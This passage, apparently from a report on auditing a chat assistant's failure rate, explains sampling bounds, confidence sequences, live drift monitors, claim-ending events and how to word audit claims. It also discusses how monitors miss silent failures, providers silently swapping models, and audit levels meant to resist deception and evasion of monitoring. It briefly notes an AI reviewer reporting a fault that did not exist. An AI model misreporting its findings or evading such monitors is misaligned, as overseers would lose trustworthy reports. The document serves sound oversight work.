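At a rate of 0.05 per cent, which the provider considers normal, $\lambda$ is 1.5 and the alarm sounds in about 2 per cent of months, or about once every four and a half years. If the rate triples to 0.15 per cent, $\lambda$ is 4.5 and the chance of an alarm each month is about 47 per cent, so the auditor is slightly more likely to miss the rise in its first month than to catch it. On average she needs $1/0.47$, or about 2.1, months to catch it, and there is a 15 per cent chance that she will have had no alarm after three months.

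At the higher rate, 3,000 conversations fail each month instead of 1,000. By the time the alarm is raised, the rise will have caused about 4,300 extra failures on average. If the reviewers miss a fifth of failures, the chance of catching the rise in a given month falls to 29 per cent and the average delay grows to 3.4 months.

Smaller rises take longer to detect. If the rate doubles to 0.10 per cent, the average delay is 5.4 months, while a rise to 0.5 per cent almost always triggers the alarm in the first month. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that a more general method also has a shorter expected delay when a model's error rate rises by more.

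Reading more conversations shortens the delay. The table adjusts the alarm threshold to keep false alarms at 2 per cent of months or fewer.

| Readings a month | Failures that trigger the alarm | False alarms at 0.05% | Rise to 0.15% caught each month | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5 | 1.9% | 47% | 2.1 months |
| 6,000 | 8 | 1.2% | 68% | 1.5 months |
| 12,000 | 12 | 2.0% | 95% | 1.1 months |

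With 12,000 readings, the auditor could instead check about 3,000 a week against the threshold of five. The average delay would be about two weeks, but she would have a false alarm roughly once a year.

She can also read more of the conversations that are most likely to contain failures. Suppose a classifier marks a tenth of the traffic as risky and that tenth contains 80 per cent of the failures. If she reads 2,400 risky conversations and 600 others, the same total as before, she should expect to find about 10 failures in a normal month. An alarm set at 17 failures would again go off in about 2 per cent of normal months. If failures triple in both groups, the alarm has a 99 per cent chance of going off in the first month.

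But if all the extra failures are in conversations that the classifier rates as safe, the alarm sounds in less than 4 per cent of months. Plain random sampling would catch the same rise 47 per cent of the time. An auditor who concentrates on risky inputs is relying on the classifier to predict where new failures will occur, so she should keep a plain random sample as well.

### Why repeated looks need a different bound

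The auditor can check the five-failure rule every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because a month's count can only grow. If it reaches five on the 18th, it will still be at least five on the 30th. Checking an ordinary confidence bound every day does raise that risk, because the bound moves up and down as readings arrive.

Suppose a reviewer reads a closed log in random order, recomputes the ordinary 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after each conversation, and stops as soon as it falls to 0.1 per cent. She stops after about 3,000 conversations if she finds no failures, about 4,700 if she finds one, and about 6,300 if she finds two. If the true rate is just above 0.1 per cent, she has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly certifying the log at each of these points taken alone, but she gets a new chance at each. If she is willing to read up to 9,200 conversations, her overall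 chance of wrongly certifying it is about 12 per cent, and that chance keeps rising the longer she is prepared to go on.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, demonstrate the problem with simulated yes-or-no data. When they checked a standard bound once, its error rate stayed within the permitted 10 per cent. When they rechecked it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon exceeded 10 per cent. Dividing the permitted error among the checks, as the monitor in *Post-Audit Mirage* does, restores the guarantee, but in Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations it gave looser bounds than the method they recommend.

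That method is a *confidence sequence*, a series of ranges that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. For the number of failures $M$ on a fixed list, a 95 per cent confidence sequence $C_1, C_2, \dots$ satisfies

$$P\big(M\in C_n\ \text{for every } n\big)\ge 0.95$$

The auditor can look after every reading and stop for any reason, including that she likes the result.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, construct a confidence sequence for lists like the October log. They spread weight over all possible values of $M$, as a Bayesian would with a prior, and update the weights after each reading. For each value, they divide the original weight by the current weight. For the true $M$, this ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one pound and plays only fair games. By Ville's inequality, such a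 gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 pounds. The auditor therefore rules out any $M$ whose ratio reaches 20, and she will wrongly rule out the true value at most 5 per cent of the time, however often she looks.

For a clean sample the rule is short. With one convenient family of starting weights, she rules out $M$ if

$$P_M(X=0)\le 0.05\times\frac{b}{b+n}$$

where $n$ is the number of readings and $b$ is a number she chooses beforehand. The ordinary bound uses 0.05 alone, and the fraction is the price of looking at will. With $b=1$, which gives every possible count the same weight, 3,000 clean readings yield an upper bound of about 7,300 failures, or 0.37 per cent. With $b=1000$, which favours rates around 0.1 per cent, the bound is about 2,900 failures, or 0.15 per cent, compared with 0.10 per cent for a single look.

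The guarantee holds even if the starting weights are wrong, as long as the auditor chooses them before seeing any data. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas found that a good guess gives the narrowest ranges and a bad one only makes them wider. They suggest equal weights for someone who has no idea of the answer. As with the ordinary bound, the auditor doesn't need to assume anything about how the conversations arose.

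This flexibility can save work. If the provider only needs to know that at most 0.5 per cent of November's conversations failed, the auditor can stop after reading about 700 conversations without finding a failure, with $b=1000$. If she finds one failure before then, she can continue to about 1,240. *Gambling-Based Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Vectors* (2024) describes the same benefit in vote audits, where a tight confidence sequence lets officials reach a decision sooner.

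### Following the failure rate in live traffic

The method for fixed lists needs a closed log. Podkopaev and Ramdas instead follow a model while it is in use. They compute an upper bound $U_0$ on its error rate from an initial labelled sample. As new labels arrive, they update a lower bound $L_t$ on the average error rate since monitoring began, using a confidence sequence. The alarm sounds when

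$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the increase that the user is willing to tolerate. The total probability of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit however long monitoring continues, even if the error rate drifts. Labels can arrive late and in batches, as they would from human reviewers.

The guarantee for drifting data requires independent observations, and conversations may not be independent. An auditor can create that independence by drawing one conversation at random from each successive block of 667. Her random draws are then the only source of chance, and the average she tracks is the actual failure rate of the traffic so far.

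An average over the whole period reacts slowly to late changes. If the assistant fails at 0.05 per cent for ten months and then at 0.15 per cent, the average takes another ten months to reach 0.10 per cent. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard remedy: start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 steps, or 20 months for an auditor who starts a test each month.

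Newer methods try to learn more from a small number of labels. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, apply the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues to live traffic, using a few true labels to correct many machine labels. The result remains valid however many times the data are checked.

They tested it on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. At each step they had one true label and 15 machine labels. From step 200 they introduced questions chosen to be too hard for the model, and its average error rate passed the tolerated limit at step 280. The new method raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for true labels alone. Better labelling models brought the alarm forward, to about step 450 with the strongest one. The gain is modest, and the main settings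 allowed a false-alarm probability of 25 per cent, which few auditors would accept. For rare failures the gain may disappear, as it did in the October example.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a 2025 method that uses no true labels. In a test on images that became gradually noisier, the method never raised an alarm during the period they studied. They point out that such methods need hard-to-check assumptions about how well the monitored model's confidence matches its accuracy.

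### Alarms on failures and alarms on inputs

Alarms on inputs are fast and take little work to run because a program can examine every conversation. Suppose medical questions normally make up 2 per cent of the assistant's traffic, or about 1,330 of 67,000 conversations on an average day, with a standard deviation of 36 if conversations are independent. A rise to 2.2 per cent would add about 130, which the provider could notice the same evening. An alarm on failures would take months to detect a similar proportional change in the failure rate.

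An alarm on inputs can go off when the change does no harm. For example, people may ask for twice as many recipes in December, and the assistant may answer them all correctly. But it won't go off if an edited system prompt makes the answers worse while the questions stay the same.

Podkopaev and Ramdas show that how large a change looks is a poor guide to how much it harms a model's performance. They altered images of handwritten digits in several ways and tested a network trained on clean ones. Shifting the digits within the image looked like the mildest change to a human eye, but it reduced the network's accuracy the most. They also added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently did more harm than their tolerance allowed.

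They also studied an alarm that responds to any departure from stable, independent data. Even with a score based on correct answers, the alarm behaved much the same during slow harmless drift as during slow harmful drift. It did not detect a harmful change that was already in place at the start, because the data were stable from then on. An auditor should therefore treat an alarm on inputs as a reason to read more of the affected conversations, and base the claim itself on failures.

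Ordinary software monitoring is weaker still. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that it usually tracks error messages, response times and availability, which can all look normal while the replies are wrong. The paper classes 53 per cent of the verifiable public incidents it studied as silent. It recommends also tracking the length of replies, their similarity to earlier ones and the age of retrieved documents. These measures can reveal a change without labels, but they cannot show that failures have increased.

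In one agent system described in *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks detected no problem during most of the incidents studied. People reading the output as users would were the best at detecting failures, and a follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), reports that they found roughly 70 per cent of the silent ones. Both papers describe a single system, and the collection of incidents favours those that tests had missed. A language model that reviewed the previous day's output found real faults, but it also reported a cut-off reply that did not exist.

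### Events that end the claim

Some changes should end a forecast at once, because waiting for failures to accumulate would expose users to a system that nobody has assessed. The claim that the October figure still applies then lapses, but the October certificate remains valid because it describes a fixed list.

| Event | Why October's result may no longer apply |
|---|---|
| New model version, including a compressed or retrained one | The same inputs may get different replies |
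| Edited system prompt or filter | The same, even if the model's name has not changed |
| New tool or document index | The assistant can fail in ways it could not before |
| New market or language | The October log may contain no such inputs |
| New user group | Familiar topics may come with different needs or wording |
| Changed logging rule | The sampling frame may omit conversations it used to contain |

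A change in what the provider logs is easy to overlook. If voice conversations contained half the failures and the provider stops logging those conversations, the measured number of failures halves even though the assistant fails as often as before.

After such an event, the auditor treats later conversations as a new population. Suppose a new model goes live on 12 November, and 1,100 of the month's clean readings come from before the change and 1,900 from after it. The bounds are then 0.27 per cent for the old model's conversations and 0.16 per cent for the new one's. Pooling the readings would still give a valid bound for November as a whole, but December's users will have only the new model. Until the auditor has enough readings from the new model, the provider can limit how many users are exposed to it by releasing it in stages.

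The provider should have to report these events before they take effect, because its staff usually know of them first. Engineers know about changes to models, prompts and tools, the sales team knows about new customers, and the legal team knows about retention rules. If the provider rents its model from another company, it needs that company to promise the same advance notice. A bank that offers the assistant to its customers should report when it extends access to a new group. The audit agreement can name a person responsible for reporting each kind of event, and state that an unreported change ends the claim from the day of the change, even if nobody discovers it until later.

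Reports alone may not be enough. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) cites cases in which commercial gateways to language models silently replaced the model that customers had requested. The paper itself studies how an outsider can check that a coding assistant service runs the model it claims to run. This is difficult because an honest provider may change the system prompt, reasoning mode, numerical precision or settings for random word choice while keeping the same model.

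Lu and colleagues tried six existing tests that compare the service with one fixed reference configuration. Each test produced false accusations against honest providers in at least one permitted configuration. When Lu and colleagues also compared part of their own evidence with a single reference, the average rate of false accusations rose from 24 to 37 per cent as the audit grew fourfold. A larger sample makes it easier to detect that two configurations differ, but it cannot show whether the provider was allowed to switch.

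The proposed remedy is to write the permitted configurations into the claim. The auditor records the real model's behaviour in each one and rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains all the evidence. For one model with nine permitted configurations, the rate of false accusations fell from 69 to 1 per cent. The method still detected most replacements, though it missed some models made by blending the claimed model with a closely related one.

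Lu and colleagues test which model is running, not how often it fails. An auditor of failures can borrow the list of permitted configurations, but also needs a bound on each one's failure rate. Suppose the provider wants to switch among three configurations without ending the claim. For each one, reviewers read its replies to 3,000 randomly chosen October inputs and find no failures. The auditor can then be 95 per cent confident that all three configurations fail on at most 0.14 per cent each of October's inputs. If the provider chooses among them without regard to the question, the overall failure rate on October's inputs is also at most 0.14 per cent. If it assigns questions by topic, each question could go to a configuration that gets it wrong, so the auditor has to add the three bounds, which gives 0.41 per cent.

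## Wording the claim and judging one

Most people who rely on the October audit will read only a sentence or two about it, perhaps in a sales brochure, and use that to decide about November. Auditors in other fields have similar readers, and some of these auditors follow written rules about what a report may claim.

### How other audits limit their claims in time

*AS 2201*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, covers audits of a listed company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in its accounts. The auditor's opinion applies to a single date, such as 31 December. The report must also warn that "projections of any evaluation of effectiveness to future periods" carry two risks. Conditions may change so that the controls no longer suffice, or people may stop following them properly. The October auditor faces similar risks, since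 users may bring new kinds of request and the assistant may start to answer old ones differently.

AS 2201 also covers the time between the audited date and the day the auditor signs. She must ask managers whether anything important has changed since the audited date and get their answer in writing. If they refuse, she must withdraw or decline to give an opinion. If she learns of something that seriously undermined the controls on the audited date, she gives an adverse opinion. If a serious problem arose only afterwards, she describes it in an extra paragraph. An auditor who closes the October log on the 31st and signs on 6 November could ask the provider the same question about those six days.

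Under another PCAOB rule, an auditor should not report that she noted no smaller weaknesses, because the audit is designed to find serious ones and may miss the rest. The statement could be true, but readers would take it as evidence that no smaller weaknesses exist. "No failures found" can mislead in the same way unless the sample size and the bound appear beside it.

Software companies often give business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses controls over security and related matters such as privacy. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists SOC 2 among the certifications that AI developers disclose. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a stated period, often six or twelve months. For the months after that period,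 the company may supply a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but the accountant does not vouch for it. The customer therefore gets the accountant's tested claim about the past and the company's untested claim about the present in separate documents.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires each audit period to start immediately after the previous one ends. An auditor who uses a sample must justify its size and the sampling method in her report, and the platform may not interfere. The sample must represent the whole period, with attention to changes in the service and, where appropriate, to groups such as minors. It should also minimise the risk of reaching a different conclusion than a review of all the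 evidence would, which is the same comparison Deming used to judge samples.

The European Commission asks for "reasonable" assurance, which it defines as high but not absolute. Its sampling rules don't set a confidence level, so two auditors who chose 90 and 99 per cent could both argue that they had complied. After the same 3,000 clean readings, the first would report an upper bound of 0.08 per cent and the second 0.15 per cent. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, platforms must publish the report three months after the audit ends, so the public always reads about a period that ended months earlier.

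Some platforms also publish figures much like the October bound. Facebook estimates the *prevalence* of violating content, the share of content views that went to posts breaking its rules. For the third quarter of 2020, it reported that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views were of hate speech. For rarer violations such as terrorist propaganda, it has sometimes given only an upper limit, for example 5 in 10,000. YouTube's equivalent for all violating videos was 16 to 18 in 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2020. Each figure describes a past quarter under the rules of that time, and a company that narrows its definition of hate speech can lower its reported prevalence without changing what anyone sees. These figures also count views rather than posts or videos, so a banned video adds to the total each time someone watches it.

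### What the new state laws require

The governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act regulates audits of AI developers, but not audits of failure rates. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the largest developers must hire independent auditors every year from 2028 to check that they comply with the act, and must publish a redacted summary.

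Hunton gives the frequency of these audits but no period that each must cover. The summary of the bill as passed by the legislature in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives no period either. A yearly audit could therefore cover twelve months or a single day. This matters when a company replaces its models quickly, as OpenAI did when it released four within seven months. The act requires a public report whenever a developer releases a new or substantially modified model, so customers will at least learn of one event that should end an older claim.

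Sources disagree about whether New York's law required an audit. DLA Piper (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. But WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York required one audit, when a developer became large enough for the law to apply. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, has no section heading that mentions audits, which fits DLA Piper's account better. WTOP News also reports that the industry group TechNet fears the Illinois audits will force private firms to make highly subjective judgements. A written definition of failure would remove some of that subjectivity, though people would still disagree about what it should include.

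### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system for auditing the companies that build the most capable models. They warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and to expire automatically when any of those conditions no longer holds. They acknowledge there is no consensus yet on how large a change should trigger a new review.

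Their proposal has four levels of assurance, which differ in how long the auditors work, how much they can see and how far they have to trust the company:

| Level | Duration | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment |
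| 2, moderate | Months at least | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | The company has made no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Hardware records confirm that the company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

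In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that the first level was achievable immediately and the second within months, but that the top two still needed research. They roughly estimated that costs would range from $300,000–600,000 for an audit at the first level to several million dollars a year at the top.

Neither these levels nor statistical confidence can substitute for the other. The 95 per cent confidence in the October audit covers the risk of an unlucky draw, but not the risk that the provider removed 5,000 bad conversations before it froze the list. An auditor who takes the provider's word for the list is working at something like the lowest level, however many conversations she reads. If she checks the list against billing records, she relies on the provider less. Her report should say which she did.

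Gomez and colleagues judge, without giving measurements, that assurance about a model's behaviour goes out of date fastest, assurance about surrounding systems such as access controls more slowly, and assurance about a company's governance slowest. The October audit is about the assistant's replies, so claims that extend its findings to later months are among those that go out of date fastest.

### The parts of a complete statement

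Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope and exclusions, its level of assurance, its conclusions and the reasoning behind them. A claim about a failure rate also needs the following details, because each can change the number or what it means.

| Part | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| System version | The same provider may run other products with other filters |
| Dates of the log, the draw and the signature | The system may have changed in between |
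| Sampling frame and exclusions, with counts | 60,000 missing conversations could raise the October bound to 3 per cent |
| Unit | The same failures can be one in 5,000 by conversation and one in 100,000 by user |
| Definition of failure | It may leave out the failure that worries this reader |
| Labelling error | If reviewers miss a fifth of failures, the bound rises by a quarter |
| Drawing method | A provider that tries many seeds in private can pick a clean sample |
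| Sample size and failures found | Anyone can then recompute the bound |
| Bound and confidence | A one-sided bound of 0.10 per cent becomes 0.12 per cent if two-sided |

If the auditor extends the claim to a later period, she adds the assumption she is making and her evidence for it. She also names the groups and attacks the claim doesn't cover, and the events after which it no longer holds.

### The October statement in full

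The example below uses the figures from the invented October audit and adds a few details. It uses the calculation that allows for failures the reviewers missed, and rounds the result up to 3,500 conversations.

> From 1 to 31 October, the chat assistant (model version 4.2, system prompt of 12 September, standard filters) held 2,060,000 conversations, according to the provider's billing records. The provider listed 2,000,000 of them and froze the list on 2 November. Of the 60,000 missing from the list, users had deleted 41,000 and a partner's app held 19,000. The auditor then rolled dice in front of witnesses to produce a seed, and drew 3,000 listed conversations at random. A conversation failed if any reply in it met the written definition in the annex. Reviewers read all 3,000 and found no failures. They also caught 80 of the 100 known failures that the auditor had mixed into their reading.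 With 95 per cent confidence, at most 3,500 of the listed October conversations failed, or 0.175 per cent. This allows for missed failures, provided that real failures are no harder to recognise than the known ones. If that bound is correct, no kind of request has more than three times its October share of traffic in November, and the assistant fails on each kind as often as it did in October, then at most 0.53 per cent of November's listed conversations outside Portugal will fail, apart from chance variation. In the five month-to-month changes between May and October, the fastest-growing kind of request grew by a factor of 2.6, but five changes are too few to rule out a larger one. The provider has promised in writing not to change the model, system prompt or filters before 1 December, and has confirmed that it changed none of them between 31 October and 6 November, the date of this statement.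 The forecast ends on 30 November, or earlier if the provider changes the model, system prompt, filters, tools or document index, opens the assistant to another market, language or user group, or changes what it logs. The auditor gives no bound for the 60,000 missing conversations alone. If all of them failed, the failure rate for the whole month could be as high as 3.1 per cent. She makes no claim about users in Portugal, where the provider will launch the assistant in November, and no separate claim about small groups, such as people with medical questions, who account for only 60 of the conversations in the sample. She did not test whether someone who tries to make the assistant fail can succeed, and she did not assess how much harm a single failure could do.

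The forecast is slightly above the provider's limit of 0.5 per cent. The earlier calculation made the same allowance for changes in traffic but assumed that the reviewers' labels were correct, and it gave 0.3 per cent. A reader given only the figure of "0.1 per cent" would not have known that the forecast exceeds the limit.

The auditor could probably solve it with a little extra reading. Suppose she had used 400 known failures and the reviewers had caught 320. They would still have caught 80 per cent, but she could be confident that they catch at least 75 per cent of failures, up from 71 per cent. The forecast would fall to 0.49 per cent.

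### Four overclaims

An accurate sentence would be "With 95 per cent confidence, at most 0.175 per cent of the listed October conversations met our written definition of failure." A marketing department could easily turn this into "The system is 99.9% safe", which omits the date and ignores failures that reviewers may have missed. It also makes a claim about safety, which the auditor did not measure. She counted conversations that met a written definition, and did not look at attacks or at how bad a failure could be.

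"Users face a risk below 0.1%" treats a rate for conversations as a rate for people. If 100,000 people used the assistant in October, they had 20 conversations each on average, and the 3,500 failures that the bound allows could have reached 3,500 different people. The claim also suggests that everyone faces the same risk, although someone who asks mainly about medicines may face a much higher one. The provider could instead write, "With 95 per cent confidence, at most 3.5 per cent of October's users had a listed conversation that failed." This follows from the bound because 3,500 failed conversations can have reached at most 3,500 users.

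The claim should read "Reviewers read 3,000 conversations, drawn at random from 2,000,000, and found no failures," with the bound immediately after it. "Independent auditors checked 2,000,000 conversations and found no failures" would be wrong, because the reviewers read only 3,000, and a sample of that size would probably still be clean if 200 of the 2,000,000 had failed.

The most tempting overstatement is probably "We are 95 per cent certain that fewer than one in a thousand conversations will fail next month." The 95 per cent applies to the bound for October's list, not to November's conversations, and the sentence leaves out the assumptions behind its forecast. A better version is "If no kind of request more than triples its share of traffic and the assistant handles each kind as it did in October, we expect at most 0.53 per cent of November's listed conversations outside Portugal to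 fail."

Accurate versions of the claim don't work well as slogans, so the audit agreement can require the provider either to quote the relevant part of the statement in full or not to mention the audit.

### Is a claim about last month any use?

A bank deciding about November may reply that it doesn't care about an audit of October. The bank has a point if the provider replaces the model on 1 November, because the audit then describes a product the bank can no longer get.

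If the assistant stays the same, the October figure can still help the bank decide whether to go ahead. A bad result might be enough to decide it. If the reviewers had found 60 failures in 3,000 conversations, the bank would want improvements before it went ahead, whatever anyone forecast.

After a good result, the bank can ask whether the requests its assistant gets wrong will become much more common. With an October bound of 0.175 per cent and a tolerance of 0.5 per cent, an unchanged assistant stays within the tolerance unless those requests become more than about 2.8 times as common. No kind of request grew that fast between May and October. But the bank's staff may know something the auditor could not have learned from the October log, such as plans for a new loan that will bring thousands of questions about repayments in November.

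Investors are used to judging the future from a record of the past. When they read a company's 31 December balance sheet in March, they still have to judge what the company will be worth in June. They would be worse off without the balance sheet, and they would also be worse off if the auditor had mixed her own guesses about June into it.

### Do readers notice the limits?

The opposite objection is that careful wording is wasted because readers will remember the number and forget the rest. Accountants have studied a similar problem for decades, the *audit expectation gap*, which is the difference between what the public expects of auditors and what auditors do.

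Porter (1993), in *An Empirical Study of the Audit Expectation-Performance Gap*, surveyed people in New Zealand and attributed half of the gap to duties that the public could reasonably expect of auditors but that existing standards did not require. She attributed about a third to unreasonable expectations and the remaining sixth to auditors who seemed to fall short of the standards.

A reader who expects the October certificate to guarantee November's traffic is being unreasonable, and clearer wording may help. But customers can reasonably expect someone to tell them when the provider changes the model. If the audit agreement doesn't require anyone to do that, the agreement needs to change, because better wording in the certificate won't fix the problem.

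Explanations alone have a poor record of correcting readers' misunderstandings. *The ISA 700 Auditor's Report and the Audit Expectation Gap* (Gold, Gronewold and Pott, 2012) describes an experiment with auditors, financial analysts and students in Germany. Some participants saw a full audit report, which explained the responsibilities of auditors and managers, while others saw only the opinion. Even with the explanations, auditors and the other participants still disagreed about the auditor's responsibilities. Gray, Turner and colleagues (2011) ran focus groups with people who used company accounts and found that they valued the audit but generally did not read the whole report.

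These studies are about company accounts, but they suggest that a paragraph of caveats at the end of an AI audit would have little effect. Investors also learn nothing about a particular company from the warning in AS 2201, because the standard prescribes its content and much the same words appear in every company's report.

The October statement is meant to avoid both problems. It puts the month and the list in the same sentence as the bound, so anyone who quotes the sentence also quotes its main limits. The forecast has its own section and an end date. The statement gives limits as numbers where possible, because "as high as 3.1 per cent" is probably harder to ignore than "some conversations were excluded".

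Whether this works better is an open question, but a provider could test it cheaply by showing some customers the full statement and others only the phrase "below 0.1 per cent". It could then ask both groups how often they expect the assistant to fail in November and whether anything could change their minds.

Accountants also limit who reads some of their reports. A SOC 2 report is meant for customers and others who know enough about the service to interpret it, and companies can use a shorter SOC 3 report for the general public. An AI provider could likewise write a full report for informed readers and a short one for the public, provided the short one keeps the date, the list and the bound together.

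### Questions to ask about someone else's certificate

A reader who receives a certificate from another provider can start with these:

1. Which version of the system did the auditor examine, and is it the one I would be using?
2. How much traffic was missing from the list, and what would the bound be if all of it had failed?
3. Does the rate count turns, conversations or users? Someone worried about customers will usually want it by user.
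4. Would the definition of failure include the mistake I fear most? It helps to ask for a few borderline conversations and see how the reviewers labelled them.
5. Who chose the sample, and can anyone repeat the draw?
6. How many known failures did the reviewers catch, and did those failures resemble real ones?
7. Does the arithmetic work? By the rule of three, a claim of 0.01 per cent needs about 30,000 clean readings, unless the sample is a large share of the list.
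8. Which sentences are about the future? Each one needs an assumption, some evidence for it and an end date.
9. Has any event that ends the claim already happened, and who would have told me?
10. Which groups were missing from the sample or barely present in it?
11. Did anyone try to make the system fail? If so, how skilled were they, how long did they have and what could they see?
12. Who chose and paid the auditor? Brundage and colleagues say that payment should never depend on the result, but add that an auditor who hopes for more work from the same company may still feel pressure to please it.
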